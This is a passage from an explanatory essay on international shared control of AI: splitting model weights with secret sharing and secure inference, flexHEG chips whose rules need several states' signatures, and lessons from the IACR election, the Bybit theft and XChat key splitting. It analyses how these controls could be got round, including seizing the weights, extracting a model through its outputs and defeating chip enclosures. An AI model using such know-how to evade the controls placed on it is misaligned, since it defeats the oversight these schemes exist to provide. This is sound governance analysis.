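The slowdown would again be small, less than 7% in earlier tests that *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites. But because the host country would control the building, it could attack the hardware to obtain the founders' shares, and it could expel the other countries' inspectors at any time.

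### Running the model on shares

The founders could run the model on shares of its weights without ever joining them, much as World compares irises. The obstacle is that the way a language model works makes this slow.

A language model passes numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies them by tables of weights and applies non-linear functions, which do more than multiply and add. Every number in a matrix product (the result of multiplying two tables) is a sum of products, so the holders need to exchange messages only once, at the end, as in World's check. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) explains that the holders need no messages at all if the weights are public, because each holder can multiply its share by a known number.

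An ordinary computer evaluates non-linear functions easily, but evaluating them on shares is slow. ReLU, one of the simplest, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each share looks random and doesn't reveal the hidden number's sign, so the holders must jointly calculate a secret bit that is 1 if the number is at least zero and 0 otherwise, then multiply the number by that bit.

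Softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions, requires finding the largest number, calculating exponentials and dividing. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PUMA*, replaced the exponential with an approximation for numbers between −14 and 0:

eˣ ≈ (1 + x/32)³²

For x = −1 this gives 0.362 instead of 0.368. The holders can calculate the 32nd power by squaring five times, but they must exchange messages after each squaring before starting the next. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) reports that a linear layer typically takes two rounds of messages and a non-linear layer takes dozens, and that non-linear layers account for about 75–90% of the communication.

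PUMA was the first system to run a model with seven billion weights this way. It took about five minutes to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Three parties held the shares, and any two could combine theirs to rebuild the weights. The design assumed that all three followed the protocol.

Progress since then has been uneven. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that use secret shares, homomorphic encryption or both. The largest conventional model that anyone had run with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record that dates from 2024, while the largest public models have passed a trillion. Das and colleagues also projected how long three of the leading methods would take to produce one token from larger models:

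| Method | 7–13 billion weights (measured) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA: two parties, with single-use keys prepared beforehand | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA: three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee: two parties, partly with homomorphic encryption | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

An unprotected model with 70 billion weights takes tens of milliseconds per token. PUMA's method would take about eleven days to produce a 100-token answer from the 405-billion-weight model. SIGMA looks much faster, but its times exclude preparation. For a model with 70 billion weights, its single-use keys would total about 1.4 terabytes and take 20 minutes to send over a fast local network. These figures support only order-of-magnitude comparisons because the systems ran under different conditions. Das and colleagues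 found only one directly comparable pair among the 1,891 possible pairs of the 62 systems.

Newer systems are faster, though often on easier problems. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as SIGMA on smaller models. On two servers, each with a modern graphics chip, a single pass of 128 tokens through the language model GPT-Neo took 5.1 seconds and used up 66 gigabytes of keys. On one model, *FuseFSS* also reduced the non-linear and related steps from 56% of the running time to 42%, so these steps no longer always take up most of it.

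FuseFSS normally treats the weights as public and hides only the user's prompt. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) also protects the prompt and leaves the weights readable on the server. This suits a hospital that wants to ask an openly available model confidential questions, but it doesn't help a project that mainly needs to keep its weights secret.

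A model split among nine holders would run more slowly than one split among two or three. In one set-up tested in *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to five nearly quadrupled the time, even without network delays. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested neural networks with as many as 63 parties, so nine is possible, but each round of messages would take longer between governments on different continents.

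The 6-of-9 threshold also makes multiplication harder. Multiplying two secrets shared this way gives a curve that takes eleven points to determine, but the nine holders have only one point each. The founders could use more elaborate protocols, which would probably be slower still. They could also lower the threshold to five, but all nine holders would then have to take part in every multiplication, so any one of them could halt the model. The five countries that already share intelligence could also then rebuild the weights among themselves.

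### Pieces that keep changing

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues at the company Pluralis, 2026) proposes a much faster way to keep a model in pieces, though with weaker guarantees. The paper considers a model that many strangers train and run together over the internet. Each participant holds a few consecutive layers, computes them in the ordinary way and passes the result on. The participants would share the income from the finished model, an arrangement that works only if none of them can leave with a full copy.

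An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names, copying different layers each time until it had them all. To prevent this, neighbouring participants regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out. Suppose one participant multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 2, so together they multiply by 12. They agree on a random factor of 3, and the first changes its number to 18 and the second to ⅔, so together they still multiply by 12. But an attacker who combined the 6 from before the change with the ⅔ from after it would multiply by 4 instead of 12.

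In a real model, the random factor is a large table of numbers T. If V is the table at the end of one piece and U the table at the start of the next, the change is:

(V · T) · (T⁻¹ · U) = V · U

Both participants then delete T. For a model with a billion weights, T has about four million entries, so guessing it is hopeless. An attacker who takes part in a change does learn that T and can use it to match pieces from just before and just after, so newcomers must wait for two changes before they join. In the type of model that most language models use, the attacker would need every piece from within three consecutive steps. Over n steps, the chance of this is approximately:

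(n − 2) · (3pR)ˢ

Here p is the fraction of the machines that the attacker controls, R the number of copies of each piece and S the number of pieces. An attacker with 0.1% of the machines, facing ten copies of each of 20 pieces, would have less than one chance in a trillion trillion of succeeding over a million steps. With 10% of the machines, the approximation is no longer accurate, and the exact formula gives a chance of about 42% in any three steps. Rules that keep participants in the same position would lower this figure, but the method still depends on no attacker or group of conspirators controlling a large share of the machines.

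Long and colleagues changed two small models 10,000 times at full precision and found almost no effect on how well they predicted text. They estimate that a change every 30 seconds would slow the model by about 3%. When they stitched together mismatched pieces of a one-billion-weight model, the result at first did no better than a model with random weights. Repairing it took at least 60% of the computing power needed to train a model of the same quality from scratch. They ran all of these tests in simulations on single machines, so the results don't show how the method would perform between real organisations.

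Volunteers probably couldn't afford 60% of the cost of a leading model, but a government could. A government that could submit its own prompts might find a cheaper attack. Participants can see the numbers that pass between pieces of the model. If the same prompt goes through before and after several changes, an attacker can compare the two sets of numbers to work out how to match the pieces. Long and colleagues consider this attack impractical and easy to prevent among strangers.

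Nine governments could each hold a fixed ninth of a model's layers. All nine would have to pool their pieces to make a full copy, and any one could stop the model by withdrawing. If each government instead held three of the nine pieces, with three copies of each piece, the model could survive the loss of any two governments. But as few as three might then assemble a full copy.

### Ways round the split

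All these designs assume that the holders are independent. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) calls this the fundamental security assumption of multi-party computation. MacAskill chose five of the founders partly because they already exchange secrets, which makes them easier to organise but less independent. Under his 6-of-9 rule, these five would need only one more holder to rebuild the weights. The rule still stops the US from rebuilding them alone, which is its main purpose.

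A country could also leave the project and train its own model. The US would be well placed to do so if American companies had built the original, since their engineers would know how. MacAskill answers that members must get approval for any very large training run, and that the project's own runs would be perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. A country that left would therefore start behind. This reply seems reasonable for the first year or two, but it depends on the other members noticing an unapproved training run.

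Someone who can use the model can also train another model to imitate its answers. Dong and colleagues say that PUMA does not defend against attacks based on a model's outputs. An enclave would not either. Ma and colleagues suggest controlling who can use a private system, limiting how often they use it and auditing its outputs. The project could do all of this, but it could hardly refuse access to its own members, who would have the most reason to copy the model.

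Delay is a more practical worry. If a hostile country launched a cyberattack and the project needed its model to respond, six governments might have to agree within minutes. MacAskill lists bureaucracy among his main concerns, although he also values the ability to slow down. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project run by the US government and recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to call an emergency pause. It suggests an alert system like CRITIC, which the US uses for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

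Decisions can be slow even when messages are fast, so the founders might make the model much easier to stop than to start. MacAskill's kill switches could work this way, though he doesn't say whether one country could use them alone. If it could, a single hostile or hacked government could shut down the whole project. The founders might accept that risk for a temporary halt but require several countries to agree before anyone destroyed chips or weights.

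The hardest problem is a host government that sends soldiers into the data centres. What it would get depends on the design:

| Design | What the host could seize while the model is running |
|---|---|
| Weights split only in storage | A full copy |
| Key released to an enclave | An encrypted copy, and perhaps the key as well through a physical attack |
| Model run on shares | A full copy if six or more shares are on its territory, otherwise nothing readable |
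| Pieces that keep changing | The layers on its territory, which it could use as a start for training the rest |

Half of the project's computing power would be in the US, so where the other founders keep their shares matters as much as who owns them. If four of them ran their machines in American data centres, the US could seize those four shares and, with its own, would need only one more. Each founder should therefore keep its share in its own country, even if that makes the model slower.

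MacAskill would counter the threat of seizure with the kill switches or, alternatively, by letting each founder destroy its own chips. Either would deny the US much of the computing power it had tried to take. But if the weights had been joined to run the model, the US could already have copied them, and if each founder could destroy only its own chips, the US would still have its own to run the copy on.

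## AI chips whose rules change only when several states sign

A government that seized a model's weights would still need many AI chips to use them on a large scale. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips that would block certain kinds of work, under rules that no state could change alone. They call the design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The UK research agency ARIA commissioned the proposal, which has three parts.

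Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor, which would check the AI chip's work against a set of rules. If someone broke into the enclosure, it would wipe the secret keys inside and could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be open source so that rival states could look for back doors.

### What the guarantee processor can see and stop

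In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second part of the proposal, which covers the engineering, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour a design in which all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The processor could also read the AI chip's memory, and it would encrypt outgoing data so that only approved chips could read it. It could therefore stop a job or prevent chips from working together. It needs access to the traffic between chips because a single chip does much the same arithmetic whether the model is dangerous or harmless.

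One possible rule limits the number of operations used to train a model. To enforce it, Petrie and Aarne would have each chip send a list of every chip that contributed and how many operations each one did. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A would read "A: 2,000, B: 1,000" and get the correct total of 3,000. A running total wouldn't work because A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

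A developer might also train up to the limit, save the model and feed it back in as new data. To slow this down, the chips could refuse unexplained data until it was three months old. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations, a developer who wanted 10²⁷ would need ten restarts, which would take at least 30 months.

The processor cannot detect what people do with the results. If a model searches a computer system for security flaws, the computation is the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them.

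### Counting the signatures

The rules would be part of the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states set the rules. An owner who sets them alone can use the chip to prove that a training run stayed below some limit, but can drop the limit at any time. When a quorum sets the rules, the chip accepts new firmware only if enough states have signed it.

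Each state would have a private key for signing and a public key, listed on the chip, for checking its signatures. Petrie and Aarne give an algorithm for the check, which in slightly simplified form is:

```
def accept_update(firmware, signatures, listed_keys, k):
    fingerprint = hash(firmware)
    valid = set()
    for state, signature in signatures:
        if state not in listed_keys: continue
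        if state in valid: continue
        if matches(signature, fingerprint, listed_keys[state]):
            valid.add(state)
        if len(valid) >= k: return True
    return False
```

The chip first hashes the firmware, so a signature on one version is not valid for any other. It then goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any from a state that is not on its list or that it has already counted. It checks each remaining signature against that state's public key and counts the state if they match. The chip accepts the update as soon as it has counted k states, and refuses it if the signatures run out first.

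Suppose that states A to E are on the list and k is four. They are voting on a lower training limit, which E opposes. Somebody has also attached a duplicate of A's signature and one from a sixth state, F:

| Signature | What the chip does | Valid signers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Counts it | 1 |
| A again | Skips the duplicate | 1 |
| F | Skips it, because F is not listed | 1 |
| B | Counts it | 2 |
| C | Counts it | 3 |
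| D | Counts it and accepts the update | 4 |

E cannot stop the update alone, but if D had also refused, the count would have stopped at three. A state that wanted its own veto would need two of the five votes. (The third part of the proposal, Aarne and Petrie (2025), *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, gives the number of votes needed to block as n − k, which is one too few.)

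The signature-verification algorithm doesn't check how old the firmware is, so the four signatures on last year's looser rules remain valid. The chip therefore also needs rollback protection, which makes it reject any version older than the newest it has installed.

### Admitting a sixth state

Suppose F wants to join. Adding its key to the list requires an update, which four of the five existing states must sign. F's signature does not count yet. If E refuses and the other four agree, F joins.

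The update also has to set the new threshold, k, and E may care more about k than about F. If k stays at four, E and one ally can no longer block a change. If k rises to five, they still can, but every future change needs one more signature.

E could also decline to install the update on chips in its own data centres. Suppose k stayed at four and A, B, C and F later signed a further change. Chips that have F's key would count four valid signatures and accept the change, but E's chips, which lack that key, would count only three and reject it. The two groups of chips would then follow different rules, even though every chip had run the algorithm correctly.

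The algorithm doesn't stop the approvers from changing the approval process. The same four states could sign an update that removes E from the list, or one that lowers k to one. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for an update to the whole system than for adjusting a number within an agreed range. To rule out a change completely, the designers would have to make part of the firmware permanent, and nobody could then repair a security flaw in that part without the users' cooperation. A permanent rule against unfair updates would also be hard to write, because a computer would have to recognise unfairness.

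### Licences that expire

If states only want proof of how others use their chips, it doesn't matter much whether owners install updates, since each proof identifies the rules the chip was following. But a stricter limit has no effect on a chip whose owner doesn't install it. Petrie and Aarne propose licences that expire. A chip would stop working unless it regularly received a new one, and each licence would specify the oldest firmware version it covered.

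For example, a chip running version 7 might have a licence until 1 March. If the next licence requires version 8, the owner must install version 8 by then or lose the use of the chip. The owner could deliver licences by hand to chips with no internet connection. Short licences bring new rules into force sooner but are more trouble for operators. The proposal gives three months as an example.

Although requiring more signatures makes a rule harder to change, it makes a licence easier to block. If all five states had to sign each licence, any one of them could shut down everybody's chips by refusing. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, so that they could disable someone's chips only if they all agreed.

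But this makes cheating easier. After all five states approve a stricter limit, A could secretly sign an extension of the old rules for one of its own data centres. Nothing comparable to a signature can prove that a state didn't sign something. The other four could ask for reports of the firmware version on A's chips, but A could claim that some chips had been lost in transit.

Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that a gap in the numbers would reveal a missing signature. This works only if no copy of the key exists elsewhere. They leave the details to further research.

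### Approving every workload

States could instead require approval for each job. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a scheme called workload approval, in which a chip runs a job only after a verifier has signed it. They estimate that it would take two to five years to develop.

| | Approving the rules | Approving each workload |
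|---|---|---|
| What the approvers sign | Firmware updates | Every job, before it starts |
| What they can stop | Any kind of work that a rule can describe | A particular job, for any reason |
| What they learn about algorithms | Little, because each chip checks its own work | Possibly a great deal |
| What happens if they are slow | The old rules continue until the licence expires | The job waits |

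Workload approval gives much finer control because a verifier can look at an unusual job and decide whether to allow it, whereas a rule has to define dangerous training in terms a chip can measure. But Scher and Thiergart warn that the verifier may need substantial access to the developer's algorithms. In a world that needed such treaties, they expect a government to guard its AI code about as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons.

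As a compromise, the verifier could approve only a short description of the job, such as the number of chips and a limit on operations, and the guarantee processor could check that the job matched it. The verifier would learn less but be less able to recognise a dangerous job. States might reserve individual approval for the largest training runs, which are rare enough for several governments to consider each one. Petrie and colleagues mention joint approval of large runs as an option if milder measures fail.

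The practical questions are much the same as for any group of keyholders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that there is no prototype of a scheme for cryptographic approval before training starts. It lists these questions as unsolved: who should sign, how to manage the keys, how much delay the approvals would add, and what to do when a signatory doesn't answer.

### Vetoes for states that are falling behind

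Aarne and Petrie argue for lasting vetoes mainly because, without them, a state that is strong now but losing ground in AI may prefer to use its military power while it still has some. Such a state may expect never to catch up, because a small lead could become permanent if AI speeds up AI research. A promise from the leader to share the benefits later would not help much, because by then nobody could enforce it.

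A veto built into the chips would be harder to withdraw than a promise. The leading state could not rewrite the rules alone, and if it started making unrestricted chips, the others would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie see the veto as leverage for a lagging state to get the leader to slow down or share its technology, and they don't expect states to use it often.

They also use a simple model to ask when two rival states would keep an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each state, and winning an AI race is worth W. A race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and otherwise the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability q. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither state gains by leaving if:

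W · (1 − d) · q < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds as long as q is below about 74%. If winning is worth 2, q must be below about 56%.

The model treats the two states as equals, which is a serious limitation because the argument is about one state falling behind. With the first set of numbers, a leader that put its chance of winning at 80% would gain slightly by leaving, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08. So the leader, which most needs to be bound, may have the best reason to leave. The model also treats losing the race as being as bad as a catastrophe, which makes leaving look less attractive than it might be.

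Aarne and Petrie themselves conclude that an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one with rules built into the chips. If a state breaks a verification-only agreement, its rivals can respond immediately with their own unrestricted chips. With built-in rules, a state might secretly learn to bypass them on its own chips while its rivals' chips still enforced them. If changes required unanimity, that state could then use the veto, which is meant to protect weaker states, to stop the others from lifting the rules on their chips.

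### Deadlock and outdated rules

The basic design in the third part requires every approver to sign each change to the rules. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most risk-tolerant approver would then decide how strict the rules could be. Adding approvers makes abuse harder but slows agreement, while AI keeps changing.

Expiring updates make a deadlock more dangerous, because all the chips lock if the approvers cannot agree on new rules before the old ones expire. The basic design therefore lets a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the old rules. With only three approvers, however, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome the power to halt the industry because they believe AI development affects everyone and should need everyone's consent. That argument is stronger for training new models than for running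 a model that a hospital already depends on.

When the rules expired, chips could fall back to a permanent minimum set of rules that still allowed small computations and perhaps approved models. Nobody could then use a deadlock to shut down hospitals, but the designers would have to decide in advance what counted as safe. If they were wrong, the states might be unable to correct the mistake.

Extending old rules has a similar drawback. A training limit of 10²⁶ operations may be sensible when states adopt it, but as algorithms improve, developers can train more capable models within the same limit. A state that benefits from this could veto a lower limit. Allowing states only to loosen the rules would protect users from new restrictions, but it would also prevent states from ever lowering the limit.

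### Chips outside the scheme

Any state that can make advanced chips can gradually leave the agreement by making chips without guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie point out that no single state has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips, so the other states would probably have some warning. Those states would also need to monitor chip factories and keep a register of powerful chips.

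Existing chips are a more immediate problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would displace others in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work on them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also predicts that older chips will run for years with few or no guarantees. Engineers could add the processors to existing chips sooner, perhaps by replacing the component that connects the chips to the network, but an attacker might find added processors easier to disconnect than built-in ones.

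The enclosure may be the weakest part of the proposal. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they can't say at what cost per chip. The cheap attacks on server enclaves in 2025 are a reason for concern. An AI chip can also give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure must let air or liquid through while keeping tools out.

Inspectors could take apart a random sample of new chips. If they examine one chip in every thousand, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips, but only a 1% chance if there are ten. Sampling therefore works much better against a state secretly training a large model, which would require many altered chips, than against model theft, which might require only one.

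### Prototypes and funding by late 2026

In July 2024, the *flex HEGs memo* predicted convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 if researchers had a consolidated programme. By April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, a prototype could measure a chip's power use, which can help identify the kind of work the chip is doing. They estimated that a full working version would cost $10 million to $100 million and thought that deployment could follow in two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing systems. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple call for a publicly backed, open research programme for such hardware.

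Work on verification has since attracted more people and some money. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reports in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that more than 100 researchers and engineers met in May to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The organisers offered research grants, and the funder Coefficient Giving was running an incubator for people wanting to start or join organisations in the field. RAND and two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, were hiring people to build prototypes of verification systems.

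Most of the methods discussed at the workshop show what chips have done but can't prevent it. Participants also wanted methods that don't require replacing or modifying data-centre hardware. Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined one that establishes what a data centre is doing by testing what is in its chips' memory, or by proving that the chips have erased it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) has a similar aim. It proposes a device that would record hashes of all data entering or leaving a group of AI chips, so rival states would not have to trust a processor inside the group. The system is still conceptual, but its parts are established technology or commercial hardware. The paper estimates that 100,000 chips producing 200 million tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, which off-the-shelf equipment could handle.

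A recorder of this kind has no rules to update and gives nobody a veto. States that relied on it would have to respond to violations themselves, as they do under most arms-control treaties. If Aarne and Petrie are right that verification alone would be more stable, states might lose little by starting with a recorder.

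## Three failures of shared control

Nobody has yet built chips that several states control jointly, but organisations outside AI have shared control of cryptographic keys for years, and some of their arrangements have failed publicly. Nobody broke the cryptography in any of the following incidents.

### A lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs some of the main conferences in cryptography. From 17 October to 16 November 2025, its members voted to fill seven posts, including the presidency. They used Helios, an online voting system designed to let people verify the count, but when voting closed, nobody could decrypt the result.

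Three members of the election committee acted as trustees. As heise online's *WTF* explains, each generated a public key and a private key. Helios combines the three public keys into one, which encrypts the votes. The matching private key is in effect the sum of the trustees' private keys, but nobody adds them up. Each trustee applies their own private key to the encrypted total, and combining the three results reveals the count.

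One trustee, the cryptographer Moti Yung, had lost his key, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The IACR called the loss an honest human mistake in a statement that appeared on a cryptography mailing list under the title *When your security is too secure*. The IACR had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or decide the outcome.

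The association held the vote again from 21 November to 20 December. Turner, a journalist at the news site DIGIT, reports that the association adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association's president, Michel Abdalla, replaced him.

The new threshold makes a loss less likely and collusion easier. Suppose that each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, independently of the others, and call this chance p. Under 3-of-3, a single loss is enough to lock the result:

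1 − (1 − p)³ = 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97%

Under 2-of-3, at least two trustees must lose their keys:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.03%

Suppose instead that an attacker has an independent 1% chance of obtaining each key. Under 3-of-3, the attacker needs all three keys, and the chance of obtaining them is p³, or 0.0001%. Under 2-of-3, the attacker needs only two, so the chance is again about 0.03%.

| Rule | Chance that the holders lose the secret | Chance that an attacker obtains it |
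|---|---|---|
| One holder | 1% | 1% |
| 3-of-3 | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |

The IACR's old rule was therefore about three times as likely to lose the result as a single trustee would have been. The new rule makes a loss about 100 times less likely and a successful attack about 300 times more likely. With these figures, the old 3-of-3 rule is the better choice only if an attack would do more than 99 times as much harm as a loss. That ratio seems unlikely for a professional association, which could ask its members to vote again. It is more plausible for the weights of a dangerous model, because a company could train the model again but could not undo a theft.

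A 3-of-3 rule also gives each trustee a way to cancel the vote. The last trustee to contribute could use the other two answers to work out the result, then claim to have lost the key if they disliked it. Nothing suggests that this happened at the IACR, but outsiders would find it hard to tell a false claim from a real loss.

The IACR's original arrangement assumed availability, meaning that every holder would still have a working key when it was needed. Having more holders than the threshold requires removes that assumption. If the number of holders stays the same, the threshold has to fall, so fewer of them need to collude. CalyxOS (2026), which develops a version of Android, kept a threshold of three but used five holders for a key that signs its software. As the table shows, 3-of-5 tolerates more lost keys than 2-of-3 and takes more people to misuse. But it needs five trustworthy people,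 and any of ten different groups of three could misuse the key.

More holders also means more work. CalyxOS bought a computer from a randomly chosen shop just before creating the shares, so that an attacker could not tamper with it in advance. Holders should test their shares from time to time, because spare shares are little use if they gradually go missing unnoticed. A trial decryption before the IACR's vote would have revealed a key that was already missing, but not one that a trustee lost during the month of voting.

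### A false display

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 began with a transfer that Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* describes as routine. Bybit was moving ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from an offline "cold" wallet to a "warm" one connected to the internet. The cold wallet needed signatures from three of six people, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). Three people signed, and thieves took 401,347 ether (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025). Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* values the loss at $1.46 billion. It was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record.

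The thieves did not need to steal anyone's signing key because they had tampered with the web page on which Bybit's staff reviewed transactions. Another organisation, Safe{Wallet}, supplied that page. The Safe Ecosystem Foundation says that the attackers, North Korea's state-sponsored Lazarus group, got in through a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* reports that investigators found malicious code had been added to the page's files two days before the theft. The code became active only for transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, so Safe{Wallet}'s other customers had little chance of noticing it.

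Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said that all the signers had seen the correct address on their screens. But the transaction they signed replaced the code that controlled the wallet, so the attackers needed no more signatures from Bybit. They emptied the wallet within 13 Ethereum blocks, or less than three minutes.

A signature covers a string of data that few people can read, so signers rely on software to describe the transaction. They judge the description on the screen but sign the underlying data. The attackers altered the software so that it described a harmful transaction as an ordinary transfer. The wallet then checked whether enough authorised people had signed the transaction, and they had.

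Adding signers doesn't help if they all depend on the same D. If an attacker has an independent 1% chance of deceiving each signer, the chance of deceiving three is one in a million. But if they all use one web page, and the attacker has a 1% chance of altering it, the chance of deceiving them all is 1%, whether the wallet needs three signatures or six. Seeing that two colleagues have already approved may even reassure the last signer.

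To catch the substitution, at least one signer would have had to decode the data itself, using software that Safe{Wallet} did not supply on a device that the web page could not control, and compare the result with the transfer Bybit had intended. Comparing screens would not have helped, because the screens matched. The signer would also have had to warn the others. Under 3-of-6 it takes four refusals to block a transaction, so if one signer had quietly declined, three of the other five could still have signed.

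Many people keep their signing keys in a hardware wallet, a small device with its own screen. The screen gives them a second view of the transaction, but often only as code they can't interpret. Approving a transaction in this form is known as blind signing. Trail of Bits recommended EIP-7730 in its October 2025 newsletter, a standard that lets the device show the details in ordinary language. The device needs a file describing how to translate each kind of transaction. If an attacker can alter that file as well as the web page, both screens will show the same false description, so someone other than the page's supplier should review the file.

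An approval threshold like Bybit's offers little protection if approvers are misled about what they are permitting. At least one approver whose signature is essential should therefore check each request without relying on the software the others use. This takes time and skill, so a finance director who signs dozens of transfers a week is unlikely to decode each one by hand. An organisation that required it would probably get careless checks.

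The effort is better spent on requests that could change the rules. At Bybit, the same three signatures that could approve a transfer could also replace the wallet's code. Trail of Bits suggests separating such roles, limiting how fast money can leave, and delaying important changes. These measures can still protect a wallet after thieves have obtained the signing keys. A one-day delay on code changes would have given Bybit time to discover the substitution, if someone had checked the pending change with uncompromised software. But it would also have delayed the repair of any flaw that thieves were already exploiting.

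Joint approval of an AI evaluation could fail in the same way. In the Gemini test, AVERI knew it was approving some code it couldn't inspect, whereas Bybit's signers thought they had seen everything that mattered. If a company and an evaluator read a proposed program on the same web page, someone who altered the page could show them both a harmless program while they signed a different one. Each side should therefore read the program on its own computer and check that the program's hash matches the hash it is about to sign.

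### Three servers with one owner

X, formerly Twitter, launched a new encrypted chat service in 2025. Each user has a private key that unlocks their messages, and X stores a backup of the key so that people can read their messages on a new phone. A four-digit PIN protects the backup, according to X's *About Chat*. A computer could quickly try all 10,000 possible PINs, so the system has to limit the number of guesses.

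For this, X uses Juicebox, an open-source protocol that splits the user's key among servers called realms. The user's device proves to each realm that it knows the PIN, without revealing it, and the realm then releases its share. Any two of the three shares are enough to recover the key. After 20 wrong guesses a realm deletes its share, so a thief who picks PINs at random has a 0.2% chance of success, but a user who forgets the PIN can lose years of messages. Someone who fully controls two realms can switch off the limit and try every PIN.

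The Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green discussed this weakness in *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging*, a June 2025 post on his blog Cryptography Engineering. As far as he knew, X ran all the realms itself, as ordinary software. He concluded that having three servers did "relatively little to protect users' secrets against the service operator". X could recover a user's key because X's owner was angry with someone, or because a court ordered it to. The key would open old messages as well as new ones, since the chat lacks forward secrecy, which would protect earlier messages by changing keys regularly.

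An engineering lead at X replied that some of the realms used hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices designed so that even their owner cannot extract the keys inside. Nora Trapp, who designed the Juicebox protocol, examined X's servers from outside and told Green that she doubted this claim, partly because the servers responded faster than HSMs normally do. She had recently warned companies against putting every realm under a single provider.

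Green also said that nobody should trust such a system with sensitive conversations until outsiders had audited it, according to eSecurity Planet's *X’s New Encrypted Chat Has Major Security Flaws Experts Warn*. X then commissioned a four-week review from Trail of Bits, whose *X XChat* (2025) lists six issues, three of them high severity. In all three, the software accepted encryption keys without proper checks. None of the six issues concerned who ran the realms. X also published a record of the ceremony in which its staff set up the HSMs, including almost seven hours of video.

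X largely accepts the original criticism in the *Cryptography primer* in its current developer documentation. It says that isolating the three realms from one another "would not mean much" by itself, because X operates all of them. X relies instead on hardware. Two of the three realms now use HSMs, so any two shares include at least one that X's administrators cannot read.

That is a real improvement, but the split itself now adds little protection against X, and the HSMs provide nearly all of it. Suppose X can read the share in its software realm and has an independent 1% chance of breaking into each HSM. It needs to break into only one, so its chance of success is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If three separate organisations held the shares and X had a 1% chance of obtaining each, the figure would be 0.03%. Even a single HSM holding the whole key would be slightly safer than X's arrangement, at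 1%. The split is more useful against outsiders, who must also get into the software realm.

The software developer Matthew Garrett raised a different objection in *Where are we on XChat security?* (October 2025). Garrett assumed that the HSMs were genuine and that X had set them up correctly. The chat app gets the realms' public keys from X's servers when it starts, so X could send different keys, place its own machine in front of the HSMs and collect the shares as they passed through. Attestation by the HSMs would let the app detect this. According to X's documentation, the realm settings still come from X's servers, so the gap probably remains. Neither Green nor Garrett claims that X has read anyone's messages this way.

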